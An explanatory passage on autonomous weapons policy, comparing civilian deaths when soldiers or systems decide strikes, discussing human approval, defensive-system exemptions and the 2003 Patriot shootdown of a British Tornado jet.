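| | Soldiers decide | System decides | System decides, with twice as many strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Civilians killed | 10 | 6 | 12 |

Tests of the weapon can't show which of the outcomes in the last two columns would occur, because that depends on how governments behave once they have it. There may soon be some evidence of that behavior, because the Pentagon plans to have a new command for autonomous warfare in initial operation by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

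An army could avoid part of the dilemma by letting the system cancel strikes but not start them. If it recognised the civilians in half of the soldiers' mistaken strikes, deaths would fall from 10 to 5, and a human would still have made every decision to kill. But the army would lose a real target whenever the system wrongly cancelled a strike.

Requiring human approval doesn't work when the delay would kill people, as when missiles are seconds away from a ship. The American directive allows for such cases by exempting some defensive systems from senior review, as long as people supervise them and they target objects such as incoming missiles. Because no person is the target, the objection to machines deciding who lives hardly applies, and insisting on human approval would get sailors killed for very little benefit.

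An automated air-defense system can misidentify its target. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after its software classified the jet as an enemy missile, and both airmen died. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and did not catch the mistake. Supporters of automation can point out that the crew's presence didn't save the airmen. Opponents can answer that the crew needed a separate way to identify the jet, and that nobody could use one if the battery had no crew.
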